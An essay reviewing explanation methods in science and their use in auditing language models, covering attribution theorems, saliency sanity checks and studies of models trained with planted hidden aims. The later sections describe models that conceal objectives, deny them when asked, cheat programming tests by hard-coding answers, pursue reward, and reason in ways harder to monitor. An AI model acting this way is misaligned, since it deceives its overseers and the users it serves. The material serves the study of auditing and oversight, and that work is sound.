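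1. Let f be the real process, such as the folding of a protein, and h a model that imitates it. Accuracy measures whether h's outputs match f's.
2. Let g be an explanation of h, such as a heat map. Faithfulness measures whether g correctly describes h.
3. Researchers calculate accuracy from outcomes and faithfulness from the model. Neither calculation uses any information about how f works inside.
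4. Two models can therefore be equally accurate and have equally faithful explanations, although only one of them works the way f does. No formula that combines the two measures can pick out that model.

Oh and Jin make their argument with three cases. The easiest to detect comes from DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to diagnose a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted some diseased areas but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps had correctly shown that the networks relied on the markers. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half of their performance at new hospitals.

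In the next case, the shortcut works in every hospital that researchers can test. Suppose staff at all of them always position sick patients differently from healthy ones for the X-ray. A model that detects the position and a model that detects the disease would then make identical predictions on all available images, and more images of the same kind would not help. To tell the models apart, researchers need an X-ray of a sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones, and they have to know enough about the disease and the procedure to create or find one.

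In the last case, the model has no shortcut and its predictions match nature on every input. Two different mechanisms can still produce the same outputs. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* gives a simple example, with two ways to program a factorial. To calculate 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, one program keeps a running product. The other sets up 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)) and works outwards from the innermost bracket. Both return 24, but an accurate description of how one works would be false of the other. Someone who knew only that a third program also returns the right factorials couldn't tell which method it uses.

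This last case proves less than the other two. A model whose predictions match nature on every input also matches it on altered inputs. Such a reaction predictor would give the right product after any swap of directing groups, so a chemist could learn from it which groups favour which positions, but not how the electrons bring this about. Oh and Jin define structure as causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, but a perfect model of how nature responds to every input would get at least these counterfactuals right.

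One reply to Oh and Jin is to build the right structure into the model. Cao and colleagues' reaction model, for example, can't create or lose atoms. A faithful explanation would show that the model conserves atoms, but the researchers built in that rule. Oh and Jin add that such a constraint doesn't fix the finer details, so the model may still carry out each step differently from nature.

Oh and Jin's argument also allows explanations to count as evidence. If faithful explanations of accurate models usually turned out to match nature, a new one would deserve some trust before anyone tested it. But researchers could establish that record only with systems they already understood, and Oh and Jin regard such a record as evidence from outside the model. The eight cases form a small record of this kind, with mixed results.

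### The argument applied to protein contacts

ESM-2 is a good test of the argument because Zhang and colleagues collected evidence on both accuracy and faithfulness. The model predicts contacts accurately, and the researchers concluded from experiments on its input, not from a heat map, that it mainly looks up pairs of short sequence patterns.

A real protein folds without access to the sequences of its relatives, so even a perfect description of ESM-2 would be wrong as a description of folding. Zhang and colleagues needed facts about proteins to see this, for example that an isoform with an exposed core is unlikely to keep its shape. They scored how much of each predicted surface consisted of water-avoiding patches that tend to make proteins clump together. For many isoforms, the average score was higher than for the same part of the full protein. The structure predictors were still fairly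 confident in these shapes, so their confidence scores did not reveal the problem.

So far, this supports Oh and Jin. But one kind of claim about nature, that particular residues touch, did hold up when researchers compared the contact maps with thousands of measured structures. The comparison gave the maps' predictions a known error rate, though the maps still don't show why the residues touch. Oh and Jin accept that a good record can justify believing a prediction.

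### Explanations as sources of hypotheses

Nick Oh, one of the two critics, had earlier defended post-hoc explanations, which researchers add to a model after training. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that these explanations can produce scientific knowledge even though they only approximate what a model does, because scientists have always learned from simplified models when they knew where the simplifications stopped working. Oh uses the term "bounded factivity" for the idea that an explanation can be true within stated limits. A second idea, "mediated understanding", is that knowledge comes from using the explanation to suggest a hypothesis, having experts judge whether it makes sense, and testing it with new measurements.

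Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on stained slices of human pancreas. Most research on the disease focuses on beta cells, which make insulin, but attention and attribution maps for the best model highlighted two other cell types and nerve tissue. The maps also led Klein and colleagues to measure the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells. They found that this distance was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

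Anyone can measure that distance in the tissue without the network, so the example shows that a map can lead researchers to something real. It doesn't show that the fat cells contribute to the disease, because the disease could also change the tissue. Oh sometimes goes further and calls the findings "genuine contributions to understanding T2D pathogenesis" (how the disease develops). Under the argument Oh later made with Jin, they would be candidate explanations. Oh acknowledges relying on a single study and not having defined how tight the bounds on an explanation must be.

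One worry is that people read what they expect into heat maps. Oh replies that human experts also rationalise their judgements afterwards. This is true, but it is a reason to check the experts too. A better reply is that researchers can examine and alter the inside of a network in ways they can't with a person, and several of the eight cases depended on this.

Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding is usually what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the real process, and not the model's opacity. Her starting example is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which two kinds of coins sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that mild preferences for similar neighbours could segregate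 a city. A how-actually explanation needs evidence that such preferences did segregate real cities, and researchers found only limited evidence of this, many years later.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies skin lesions from photographs, and its link is strong because doctors already know a lot about how a lesion's appearance relates to melanoma. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but its link is weaker because it relies partly on which tests doctors had ordered. The third predicts people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network also used grooming and photographic conventions. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time, but this accuracy did not connect it to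 the theory.

The comparison supports Sullivan's point that outside evidence matters, but Schelling wrote down the rule that moves the coins in his model, so researchers knew which mechanism to look for in real cities. Nobody writes such a rule for a neural network, and a heat map may be the only source of a hypothesis about its mechanism. If the map is unfaithful, researchers will test a hypothesis that doesn't reflect how the network works. Sullivan considers saliency tests good enough to give a general idea of how a model works, which is too optimistic given how often the maps in these cases were wrong or ambiguous.

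*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) questions the analogy with simple models like Schelling's. It treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without its underlying mechanism, and that description fits ESM-2 well.

All sides agree that an explanation can suggest hypotheses and that claims about how nature actually works need further evidence. They disagree mainly about how much an explanation is worth before that evidence is available. Sullivan thinks an accurate model can already provide how-possibly explanations. Oh and Jin reply that a feature becomes a serious candidate only when it fits existing theory, matches what researchers know from similar systems, or can be tested. Sullivan's medical-records example doesn't settle this, because it directly shows only that one model can predict many diseases, not what might cause any of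 them.

### A theorem about attribution scores

The philosophical dispute takes for granted that researchers can obtain a faithful explanation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that popular attribution methods can fail earlier, at describing how the model itself responds to a changed input. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

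- **Completeness:** this is the property already described for integrated gradients, except that the method may average the output over several reference inputs.
- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have on its own.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the reference must include values outside the range of changes that the researcher cares about, as a black image or a set of training data normally does. Second, the possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line behaviour further away, as neural networks of moderate size are.

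An invented example with one feature shows the problem. Three models predict an enzyme's activity from its temperature. The reference is 20°C, the input is 50°C, and each model's prediction changes in straight lines between the temperatures shown. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the predicted activity at 50°C minus the predicted activity at 20°C.

| Model | 20°C | 45°C | 50°C | 52°C | Score |
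|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 35 | 40 | 42 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 40 | 32 | 30 |
| C | 35 | 35 | 40 | 42 | 5 |

A and B have the same score, but warming the enzyme from 50°C to 52°C raises the predicted activity in A and lowers it in B, so no one can tell from the score alone whether a little more heat would help. A and C respond identically to any temperature between 45°C and 52°C, but A's score is 30 and C's is 5.

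Suppose a researcher answers "more heat helps" 70% of the time when the score is 30. The answer is then right 70% of the time for A and 30% of the time for B, which adds up to 100%. Any other rule based on the score gives the same total, and so does tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. For any two ways that a model might behave near the input, the possible models include one of each kind with the same score. If specificity and sensitivity are the worst-case chances of recognising each kind of behaviour, then

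specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem also occurs in some very simple models. One example is f(x) = ax² − x at the input x = 1, with a drawn from a standard bell curve and reference inputs of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers. The score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens for about 31% of the models.

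They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on protein location in *E. coli*. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the scores predicted the direction of the change in output or the output's sensitivity to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in nearly every test. Plain gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result is less relevant to medical heat maps than it seems, because the tests changed one pixel at a time and doctors are interested in whole regions.

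### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about responses to changes, so it doesn't conflict with the climate experiments in which integrated gradients recovered known contributions. In the enzyme example, a score of 30 correctly measures how much higher the activity is at 50°C than at 20°C, but it is a mistake to use it to predict what happens at 52°C.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for features that vary continuously, and say that the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values. The theorem doesn't directly cover a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a molecule contains a fluorine. If that were a model's only feature and the reference had no fluorine, the score would equal the effect of removing the fluorine. When several groups interact, the scores again depend on how the method divides their combined effect among them.

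The theorem doesn't cover raw attention weights either, because they add up to 1 whatever the model predicts. Being outside the theorem doesn't make them more reliable, since different attention weights can give the same output, as in the ethanol example.

Gradients correctly show whether a model's output is sensitive to a feature if the change in that feature is small enough, and how small it must be depends on the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the possible models to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. By this definition, the gradient at one point is not informative if the model could be any smooth function, because the function can bend in any way nearby. It becomes informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small,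 or if the explanation comes with a guarantee that it holds in the surrounding region.

Simple models can also be hard to explain when their features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can't represent some very simple functions of one correlated group, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of features) at once. Suppose two genes always rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that uses the first gene, and another may produce an equally accurate model that uses the second. A ranking that orders the two genes the same way for both models will be wrong about at least one model. Many genes are co-expressed, so this is a practical problem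 for biology.

Changing the input many times and recording the output shows more directly how a model responds. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many trials this takes if the output can't change faster than a known rate. About 20,000 trials are enough to test whether changes of up to 5% in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, detecting a sensitive model over 90% of the time with no false alarms. For a single feature with the same limits, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five trials. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing every combination of changes to a whole protein or tissue slide would be impossible. Testing a few chosen groups of atoms takes little computation, and this is how Kovács and colleagues found that the Molecular Transformer ignored directing groups.

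## Auditing AI systems when no accepted science can check the explanation

In the scientific cases, researchers could compare an explanation with something outside the model, such as a measured protein structure or a gene-silencing experiment. An auditor of a language model often has no such reference. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chat model has a hidden aim, such as favouring one country's interests when it gives policy advice. A tool that reads the model's internal activity applies the label "loyalty to a government" to part of it. No laboratory can measure what loyalty should look like inside a neural network, so the auditor cannot check the label against a measurement. Asking the model may not help, because a model with a hidden aim could deny it.

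An auditor's task is easier than a biologist's in one way, because the auditor is studying the model itself and a faithful explanation of it would be enough. A biologist has to get from that explanation to a claim about nature, and Oh and Jin argue that faithfulness can't justify that step. But it is hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful when nobody knows what the correct one is. To get around this, researchers have mostly tested their tools on models they scrambled or planted something in, so that they know part of the answer.

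### Scrambled weights

The oldest of these tests was developed for image networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that a map that explains a network should change when the network does. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two versions of the test. In one, researchers replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and redraw the map at each stage. In the other, they shuffle the labels of the training images, so that the network can't learn the real task, and check whether the maps still highlight the parts of an image that matter for that task.

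Some methods failed badly. When the researchers scrambled a network that had classified a picture of a bird, the plain gradient map changed a lot, but the map made by multiplying the gradient by the input showed the bird's outline throughout. A network trained on shuffled labels recognised handwritten digits no better than chance, yet many methods still drew a sensible-looking map for the digit 0. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed.

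The digit is white on a black background, and black pixels usually have the value zero, so a method that multiplies by the input can shade only the digit, whatever the network has learned. A reader sees a 0 and assumes that the network found it. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to edge detection, which finds outlines in an image without any training.

Arun and colleagues later applied the weight test to chest X-rays, and the method that best matched the experts' outlines failed. The test needs no experts or outlines, so it works equally well for a language model. But passing it only shows that an explanation depends on the model. A method that shaded the least important words would also pass, because its shading would change when someone scrambled the weights.

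### Interpretable features in untrained language models

Auditors of language models often use sparse autoencoders, the extra networks that Kendiukhov used to split Geneformer's internal vectors into features. A large autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers have another language model read passages where a feature is active and write a short explanation, such as "words about sailing". To test the explanation, they give a language model new passages with some words marked, and it uses the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those words. They score these judgments with an AUROC, and many researchers have taken a high score as a sign of a good feature.

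Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score requires the model to have learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the internal vectors of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
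- the model as it was before any training
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained model's vectors for individual words left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a stable representation

The researchers scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The test separated trained from random models less well as the models grew.

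A random network can produce interpretable features because its input is already interpretable. The word "whale" enters the network as the same vector every time. Random layers transform that vector, and the result varies somewhat with the surrounding words but stays recognisable. An autoencoder can then find a feature that is active on "whale", and the explanation "the word whale" is correct, but it shows only that the network received the word. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random layers themselves add some of the sparse structure that autoencoders detect, but they leave the question open.

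One measure did separate the models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activity spreads over different words:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word i. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that is active only on "whale" has an entropy H of 0, and one that divides its activity equally between "whale", "ship", "sea" and "harbour" has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. But high entropy does not guarantee that a feature is meaningful, because the control also had high entropy and its features were nearly impossible to explain.

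The result resembles the variance baseline for Geneformer, but with the identity of single words in place of a property of single genes. It also shows why Kendiukhov's matches between Geneformer's features and biological databases need to be compared with those from an untrained network. Kendiukhov could also compare the features with silencing experiments, whereas an auditor who finds a complex feature labelled "deception" has no separate measurement of deception to compare it with.

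The problem may be worse for language than for other data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork isn't a single input token, and neither are many of the things auditors look for. A random network would probably also have a feature that is active on the word "lie", but it should not have one that is active when the model gives an answer it has calculated to be wrong.

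### Flaws that nobody named in advance

Scrambling a model tests the tool on a network with nothing to find. An auditor also needs to know whether the tool would reveal a real flaw, especially one the auditor hasn't thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using image networks that estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, assess knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds.

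They planted shortcuts by adding a signal (a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many switched class. They called a network flawed if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did for any class or signal. They then compared heat maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table shows results for three of the four attribution methods, with the tag on hand X-rays.

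| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and sound networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they also highlight it, only somewhat less, when the network does not use it (second row). An auditor who saw a bright tag could easily conclude that a network relies on the tag when it does not.

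The third row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. With guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, the flawed and sound networks gave nearly the same maps, so nothing would alert the auditor. With the other two methods, the maps differed considerably. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that these methods don't reveal an unknown tag, and this is probably right, because an auditor normally has only one network and so has no other maps to compare. Even with two networks, the difference would be hard to interpret, because Arun and colleagues found that maps from two separately trained networks of the same kind can differ this much without either having a planted flaw.

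None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using a network that identifies dog breeds. Without any explanation, the median rating of a flawed network was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, it was 3, the midpoint of the scale. One of the three also lowered the rating of a sound network to 3, so part of the effect may be general suspicion.

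The only group that gave the flawed network a median of 2 knew that there might be a shortcut and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. TCAV can't test a concept that nobody has thought to define. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, but it also evaluates them with flaws that the researchers planted.

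The audit of the model that diagnosed lung infections from X-rays went better because DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted letters that were visible and obviously irrelevant. Kovács and colleagues also had an advantage, since any chemist would expect fluorine to matter in a Friedel-Crafts acylation and would notice its low score. A hidden aim in a language model may be more like the blurred background. It need not correspond to any particular word in the input, and an auditor may not know what to expect. But an auditor can hold thousands of different conversations with a language model, a much broader search than looking at a few heat maps.

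### Planted aims

McCloskey and colleagues invented binding rules so that they would know which atoms a heat map should shade. Researchers now do the same with language models, by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking someone else to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

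Three successes out of four are encouraging, but all four teams examined the same model. Human auditors are also scarce, and they can't audit a model again once they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI auditor instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, one invents citations about AI safety, and one gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it in the model.

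Many of these models readily confessed to their planted behaviours, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. The milder method used conversations in which another model had rewritten the confessions. The stronger method also penalised the original confessions. The researchers combined fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions to produce 56 models.

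The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
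| Chat, and raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, and forcing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, and any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

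The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts at once. Without it, the auditor often didn't use its extra tool. In two thirds of the attempts where it could give the model raw text to continue, the auditor never did.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse than the three techniques with a helper. These tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents with the milder suppression, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger suppression. Chat alone is the simple baseline here, as variance was for Geneformer. Doing worse than this baseline is less damaging, because chatting with a model is a legitimate way to learn about it.

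Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a case where sparse autoencoders helped. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, and the auditor found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder's features. The features pointed to AI governance, and the auditor then asked about it. This sequence is plausible, but testing 12 tools on 56 models gives 672 comparisons, and a few would show a difference this large by chance. Across all the models, autoencoders gave little benefit. Three other tools also did better on this model, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

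A correct highlight does not always lead to the right hypothesis. One target model cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the auditor still asked only general questions about code and missed the cheating. The auditor was also misled when Sheshadri and colleagues shifted the models towards honesty, because the models often confessed to faults they did not have.

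Allowing ten guesses also makes the success rates higher than a company would see in practice. Flattery is one of the planted behaviours, and an auditor could put it on every list without talking to the model, so guessing alone would sometimes succeed for such behaviours. In a real audit, nobody knows which of ten suggestions is right, and finding out takes further experiments.

### From planted behaviour to behaviour that arose in training

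A company mostly wants to find problems that nobody planted. AuditBench gives some indirect evidence on whether success with planted problems carries over to those, because the same behaviour was much easier to find when the researchers had planted it one way rather than another. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest kind of model (trained on documents, with the milder suppression) and in 22.2% on the hardest (trained on conversations, with the stronger suppression). On the hardest kind, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points.

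The best tool's average success rate can mislead. The tool, which gives the model raw text to continue, worked in 58.0% of attempts on average across four kinds of model. It worked in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two kinds trained on documents, so it must have worked in only about 31% of attempts on those trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own hidden behaviour will tend to write more of the same when asked to continue a document. The tool was probably recovering this planted text, which would not exist for a behaviour that arose by accident. Near-copies in the test set inflated the accuracy of the reaction predictors in a similar way.

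Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit. They cite Minder and colleagues, who found that training on a narrow topic changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a behaviour that emerges over the whole of training could be more diffuse. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, help an auditor find planted behaviours by comparing each neuron in a model with the same neuron before the behaviour was planted. This also depends on the behaviour having been added separately, and a problem that developed gradually may leave no clean earlier version to compare against.

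Natural problems could also be easier to find than planted ones, because most models that have them weren't trained not to confess, and a company can examine the training data. The sabotage test listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 was one of the easier cases, since it used models trained to sabotage the company overtly. Tests on models with planted problems therefore don't give a reliable lower or upper limit on how often audits would find natural ones.

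McCloskey and colleagues' labels followed the invented binding rules exactly, so an explanation that pointed to anything else was wrong about the rule. But Llama 3.3 already had other behaviors before anyone planted new ones. If an auditor reports one of those, AuditBench counts the report as a failure, even though it may be true.

A better test would record a tool's findings about a new model before the model's release, then compare them with the problems that users and investigators later discover. Thorstenson's test on newly published protein structures used the same idea. This test would take longer for language models and would still miss problems that nobody ever discovers, but it would measure the tool's success on behaviour that nobody planted.

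### Turning internal activity into text

Features and heat maps need someone to interpret them. Some newer tools translate a model's internal vectors directly into sentences. An early one, *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer questions about another model's vectors, but training it required examples of vectors with correct descriptions, which are hard to obtain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train on vectors that have no descriptions. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study:

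1. The first copy receives a vector h from the model and writes a few paragraphs about it.
2. The second copy reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector, giving ĥ.
3. Training rewards both copies for making ĥ close to h.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average vector. A second copy that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

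A good reconstruction shows that the explanation contains much of the information in the vector, but individual sentences in it can still be false. Given an input text on Korean historical records, the first copy named a source that did not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring words. The researchers could check this only for claims about the input text, which anyone can read, so it is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

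A vector can also contain information that the model hardly uses, as Lu and colleagues found for LatentChem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether editing the text would change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", and the text suggested that it was already planning to use "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the text, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's internal activity. The rhyme then changed as intended about half the time.

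Adding "mouse" to the model's activity might make the word more likely even if the model had no plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the text to replace "reward" with "penalty", the model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change to its activity. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the text described something the model was using. The experiment resembles Kovács and colleagues' swaps of directing groups, except that it changes the model's activity instead of its input, and there is no chemistry textbook to check the answer against.

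Anthropic also uses the method to estimate how often its models represent a situation as a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the text showed signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, on 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The comparison with real conversations is essential because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript if the text for any of 50 sampled words mentioned a test. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test for one word in 200, and these errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%, of all transcripts.

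It is still unclear whether the tool detects that the model represents the situation as a test, or only that the text looks like one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made some test scenarios more realistic, and the measured rate fell as they had predicted, but it would fall under either explanation. They also altered the model's internal activity to raise or lower its awareness of being tested, and the rate followed. This is better evidence because the scenario stays the same, but the tool reads the same internal activity they altered, so some of the change may follow automatically.

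The most direct result for audits comes from a test on the model that Marks and colleagues had built. One hidden motive caused dozens of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and the auditor had to name the motive. An AI auditor without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with text from the new tool, and in under 3% with other interpretability tools.

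This is a clear improvement on one model, but the rate is still low. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success 72% of the time. But in a real audit, the correct answer would be mixed in with about nine wrong ones, and no one would be there to identify it.

The tool has also helped with a problem that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's text suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, often before anything in the question hinted at it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The training data provided the outside evidence that audits usually lack.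 However, this is a single case, and the strange behaviour was already visible. Finding its cause is easier than discovering a behaviour that no one has noticed.

### What these tools are used for in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities partly because of such results. For years its main goal was to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

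Auditors can now learn less from what models write. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and people or other models can check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning internally, tools that read internal activity become more important, whether or not they are ready.

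Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate this activity into text. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is sensible given the evidence. A monitor that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if it prompts someone to look more closely, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the text to suggest hypotheses that other methods then test. If the monitor flags nothing, that does not prove that nothing is wrong. Anthropic also notes that the tool is impractical to run on every word of a long transcript, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every vector it reads.

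Other methods may need less compute or be more accurate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers with one matrix multiplication per layer. They present it as an early result, and it will need the same checks.

### A worked audit claim

An invented example shows how an auditor could combine these checks. A company uses a language model to compare software products. A tool that describes the model's internal activity in text often produces phrases such as "steer the customer towards Northwind", one of the suppliers. The model never says anything like this to customers. The auditor claims that the model recommends Northwind's products more often because Northwind makes them, and that the internal activity the tool describes is part of the cause.

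The baseline is a second language model that is given the same conversations, but not the internal activity, and asked to infer the first model's goal. If its answers mention a preference for Northwind as often as the tool's do, the tool has added nothing to what anyone could read in the conversations. The auditor should also run the tool on an earlier version of the model that shows no such preference, to check whether the tool tends to report customer steering whenever a conversation involves a sale.

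**The first intervention** changes the input. The auditor writes 200 new pairs of product descriptions and shows the model each pair twice, first with Northwind's name on one product and a rival's on the other, then with the names swapped. If the names don't matter, Northwind should win about half of the 400 comparisons, regardless of the quality of the products.

Suppose the model picks the same product both times in 116 pairs, follows Northwind's name in 70 and follows the rival's name in 14. Northwind then wins 116 + 2 × 70 = 256 of the 400 comparisons, or 64%. If the names had no effect, the 84 pairs in which the choice changed should have split about evenly, and 70 to 14 is six standard deviations from an even split. Repeating the test with another supplier as well known as Northwind would show whether the model just prefers familiar names.

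**The second intervention** changes the model's internal activity. The auditor edits the tool's text so that it describes a model with no preference between suppliers, rebuilds the vectors, and adds the difference between the new and original vectors to the model's activity while it answers. As in the experiment with odd numbers, the edit should not contain the answer the auditor hopes to see. For comparison, the auditor also tries adding random vectors of the same length.

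The auditor has to record the prediction before either intervention. For example, the auditor could predict that Northwind will win at least 58% of the swapped comparisons, and that the edit will remove at least half of the excess over 50% while random vectors will remove less than a quarter. Each part can fail separately. If Northwind wins about half of the comparisons, the claim is wrong, however convincing the tool's text was. If Northwind wins 64% but the edit removes no more of the excess than random vectors do, the model does favour Northwind, but the auditor has no evidence that the tool found the reason. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a reason to run these trials instead of trusting a score, because the trials measure how the model responds to the change in question.

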